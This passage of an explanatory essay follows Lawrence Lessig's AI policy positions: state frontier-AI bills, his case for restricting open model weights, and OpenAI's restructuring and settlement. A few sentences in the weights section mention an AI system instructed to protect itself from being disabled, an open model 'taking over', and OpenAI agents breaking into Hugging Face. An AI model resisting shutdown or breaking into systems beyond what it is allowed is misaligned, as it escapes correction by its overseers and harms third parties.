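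That November, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Lessig called for more direct government regulation, arguing that companies are ill-equipped to govern themselves. His next public endorsement was for a milder measure, California's SB 813, which he supported by signing an April 2025 letter published by Fathom (2025). Under the bill, independent bodies accredited by the Attorney General would write safety standards, and developers who chose to follow them would receive certain legal protections. His support for the bill is hard to reconcile with the Nation essay, in which he criticised companies for wanting safety to be optional and saw no good reason to excuse software developers from the ordinary duty of care.

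California's SB 53 has since put several of SB 1047's provisions into law: the published safety framework, the incident reports and part of the whistleblower protection. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 also left out the annual outside audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires published frameworks and restores the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 brings back the annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

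### Why Lessig treats weights differently

The Economist published Lessig's essay on open models in July 2024, shortly before the joint letter. Pedro (2024) summarises its proposal in a reader's blog post, *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*. Lessig divides a model into its source code, its training data, the inference code that runs the finished model, and its weights. He would let developers share the first three freely so that others could learn from them, but would put significant restrictions on the weights.

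Cost helps explain the division. People who have only the code and data must still pay for training, which can exceed $100 million for a frontier model, whereas anyone with the weights already has the trained model. The restriction would do less to stop a hostile government, which could afford the training. It also reverses the usual practice of companies that offer open-weight models, which release the weights but keep their training data private. That practice is one reason Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for truly open-source models. Sharing the data without constraint would also mean distributing copies of copyrighted books, which goes well beyond the use in training that Lessig considers lawful.

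Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* quotes Lessig's conclusion about the misuse of highly capable models: "At some point, that risk is clearly too great." He didn't think that point had arrived. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview from the same period, he accepted that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but said future ones might. He compared releasing such a model to giving away a bomb that might be impossible to defuse. He was especially worried about someone deploying a system with instructions to protect itself from anyone who tried to disable it.

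This position is compatible with most of what he said about SB 1047. He wanted limits on dangerous models, and the bill let developers release any weights that did not pose an unreasonable risk. It did not single out open release or require the state's permission. But its ban on unreasonably risky releases did restrict access, and that ban was the part of the bill closest to his Economist argument. He could have defended it openly in The Nation instead of denying that the bill restricted anything.

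Lessig told Transformer that he would worry less if chips had kill switches for dangerous models, if developers could stop users from removing a model's safeguards, and if researchers better understood how to control AI. He said none of these existed. A kill switch would work only on chips that had one, so older chips could keep running a dangerous model for years.

### The case for open weights

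Supporters of open weights usually begin their case with open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that such software now supports most of the internet and many systems used by the American military. Siegel (2026) adds that a locked-down system "teaches almost no one". Lofgren stressed competition, since small companies can build on models they could never afford to train. She and Eshoo also considered openness critical to safety, because it lets outsiders examine a model.

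Lessig called the argument from software "obviously fallacious". He said that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb, and that a person can believe in Linux, the open-source operating system, without wanting to open every risk to the world. The nuclear comparison is poor because language models, unlike bombs, have thousands of everyday uses. Lessig himself accepted that open models may be the only way for poorer countries to get access to AI. A better reason to doubt the software analogy is that Linux users protect themselves by installing fixes when someone finds a flaw, whereas a malicious user of an open-weight model has no reason to install a safer version. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also go beyond the software analogy by considering computing power and several other components separately.

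His proposal to share code and data addresses part of Siegel's concern about learning. It helps competition much less, because a small company with the code but not the weights still cannot afford to train the model.

The evidence of added risk was thin in 2024, as Lofgren said, and the federal report she cited recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. By late 2026 the risk was easier to see, at least in cybersecurity. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were closed models, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, people may be able to download models with similar abilities during 2027.

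Restricting American releases might not prevent this, because Chinese developers also release weights, and Stanford HAI describes Chinese AI as closing the capability gap. Lofgren and Eshoo had warned that developers would release models in other states and Californians would download them from there. Wiener replied that SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would cover most large American developers, but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

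Another objection is that restricting open models concentrates power. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake* (2026), describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which the best models stay behind paywalls. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) says that in June 2026, federal export controls caused users worldwide to lose access within hours to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's closed models. The company and the government then negotiated in private for 18 days before the government lifted the controls. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that way, which is Lessig's point. But users who depend on a closed model can lose it overnight through a decision they have no part in. Lessig wants regulation to limit corporate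 power, but regulation does not protect users from the government itself.

A possible compromise is to release weights late. Poorer countries would still get good models later, and defenders would have time to prepare. OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, according to AI Frontiers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier. It argues that the closed models' lead limits the danger of an open model taking over, but presents people misusing one as the greater concern.

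Whether a delay is enough depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better closed model can look for flaws and fix them before attackers have the same tools. A few months' warning helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Lessig's argument for withholding weights is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, but he never said how capable a model must be before its weights become too dangerous to release.

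## Why did Lessig oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and what came of it?

When a company keeps the weights of a powerful model private, as Lessig wants, its directors decide who can use the model and for what, so it matters whom they serve. OpenAI's directors had to serve a charitable purpose, but in December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended its charity's control over the business. In April 2025, Lessig filed a court brief opposing the plan on behalf of 12 former employees and signed an open letter against it in his own name. OpenAI eventually adopted a structure that gives the charity less control than it used to have, but much more than the company first proposed.

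### How the charity controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. So it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

The nonprofit's board managed this subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI.

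Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It would run the business without the nonprofit, which would hold shares in the company and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

### The former employees' brief

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, was already suing the company for abandoning its mission. On 11 April 2025 Lessig asked the federal court to accept an amicus brief from the 12 former employees. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lessig had represented since the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

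The clients argued that OpenAI's mission depended on nonprofit control. Their main example, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, was a promise in the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles. OpenAI says there that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The clients said a company run for shareholders could not credibly make this promise, because its investors would want it to keep competing.

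They also said that when OpenAI recruited them, managers presented nonprofit control as a reason for people worried about safety to join, and that some turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. They argued that the conversion would therefore "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", as quoted by NBC San Diego.

One of the 12, Todor Markov, added a sworn declaration. He called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his role in the exit agreements, and concluded that OpenAI had used the Charter as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff. Markov could testify to what Altman told employees, but he was inferring why OpenAI wrote the Charter. He worked for Anthropic by then, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. But much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if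 Musk won. He also said that his concern was the nonprofit's control and had nothing to do with Musk.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. OpenAI was then asking her to dismiss some of Musk's claims. A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so more testimony about the facts was of little use to her. Her refusal therefore doesn't show whether the former employees were right.

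### The open letter

The second document, Not for Private Gain (2025), went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. More than 30 people signed it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, is listed first, and Lessig appears among the law professors and economists. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, noted that an earlier petition from California nonprofits had focused on getting a fair price for the charity's assets. The new letter argued that the charity should not sell its control at any price.

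Its legal argument starts with the duties of a charity's directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court said that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, so building AGI first is at most a means to that end. Humanity cannot sue the directors, but the attorneys general can sue on its behalf. Jennings had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Bonta had it because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California.

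They had authority over the business only through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit lost control, only shareholders could sue the company's board for neglecting its public purpose, and they would usually have a financial reason to want more profit and less public benefit. This is close to what Lessig means by institutional corruption, though the letter does not mention it, because the influence would be legal.

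The signatories compared six safeguards in OpenAI's old structure with what the plan would leave in place. The plan would remove the priority of the mission over profit and the directors' enforceable duty to the mission. AGI would by default belong to the company rather than the nonprofit, and press reports suggested that the profit caps would go too. OpenAI had not said whether it would keep a majority of independent directors or its promise to help a safer rival.

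The letter illustrates why money could not make up for this with a hypothetical charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology, which sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the proceeds on other good causes. The letter also cites a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. That case did not bind courts in Delaware or California, and a court might still have let OpenAI's directors judge how best to serve the mission.

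The argument also depends on the nonprofit's control having been valuable, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that it was. The nonprofit's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days after nearly all the staff supported him. The letter's signatories accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power, while the nonprofit was in charge. They respond in a footnote that the attorneys general should enforce the commitment instead of letting OpenAI drop it. That is reasonable, but it means keeping the old structure would not have been enough. The signatories accepted this and asked for a board with its own staff, budget and information.

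### OpenAI's case

OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Its reply to the earlier petition, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), adds that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up, AGI might come from companies with no charitable mission. It also pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations, and that its own nonprofit would continue, with far more money than before.

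OpenAI did need capital. But according to the letter, its argument for restructuring makes sense only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI first, and the best reason to think so was the nonprofit control that OpenAI wanted to remove. This is a strong point, though the Charter also says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to have much influence, and a charity gains little from controlling a company that nobody will fund.

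The signatories agreed that a commercial company like OpenAI's rivals might build AGI responsibly, but they objected that OpenAI had promised donors and employees something different and had benefited from the promise. They were also unimpressed by the prospect of a richer nonprofit, because its new shares would only replace an economic interest it already held, and OpenAI had put no value on the control the nonprofit would give up.

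The opponents' most effective reply was that investors' complaints about profit caps and unusual shares were not a reason to end nonprofit control. Later events partly supported them. OpenAI kept a form of nonprofit control, and SoftBank still completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Fletcher School. But the nonprofit's control was weaker than before, so the investment does not show that SoftBank would have accepted the old arrangement.

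### The reversal and the settlement

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, crediting conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The open letter had appeared 12 days earlier, but Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies.

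A week later the letter's organisers replied with a follow-up, Not for Private Gain (2025), which Lessig did not sign. They warned that the nonprofit could choose the company's directors and still not control the company. If those directors favoured profit over safety, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but the law would require their replacements to balance the same interests, and the replacements might reach the same decision. The organisers therefore wanted the company's founding certificate to put the mission first.

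The attorneys general obtained part of this. California's reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's issued a matching statement the next day. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring on certain conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

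The powers have important limits. The directors must consider only the mission when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but they can weigh the mission against profit when deciding whether to lobby against an AI safety bill. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published partly defines the safety committee's powers.

At the time of the settlement, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI had a year to add a second director who was not on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The safety committee now has the legal power to veto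 releases, but that power will make a difference only if the committee is willing to use it against the company's commercial interests.

When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), another document Lessig did not sign, raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. OpenAI's description weakens that objection, since the award depends on the price after 15 years, not on how soon the company reaches the target. The award still gives the nonprofit a reason to want the company to grow.

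The settlement compares with the open letter's main demands as follows.

| Demand | Outcome in October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit and the race to AGI | Only in safety and security decisions | Partly met |
| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce this | Attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the settlement, which gives outsiders no new right to sue | Partly met |
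| Profit caps stay | OpenAI removed them and gave the nonprofit shares | Refused |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to help a safer rival | The company must publish the Charter, but its founding certificate does not contain the promise | Partly met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no special right to it | Refused |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Most must be independent, but the company's board judges who is | Partly met |
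| Attorneys general oversee the changes | They get regular meetings, notice of major changes and experts at OpenAI's expense | Met |

The clearest loss is OpenAI's ability to refuse Microsoft access to AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. It is harder to judge whether the nonprofit did well financially. Its stake is larger than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025, but it gave up all profits above the caps, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps or the extra shares to compare what the nonprofit gained with what it gave up. The organisers concluded that the restructuring plainly did not advance the mission but was a substantial improvement on the original plan.

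### The end of Musk's suit

Musk's case continued after the settlement, and in May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His claims failed because he had brought them too late, so the verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the question on which Lessig's clients had wanted to give evidence. An appeal would have to overcome the finding on timing before a court could reach that question. Public comments from Lessig on the verdict or the settlement are hard to find.
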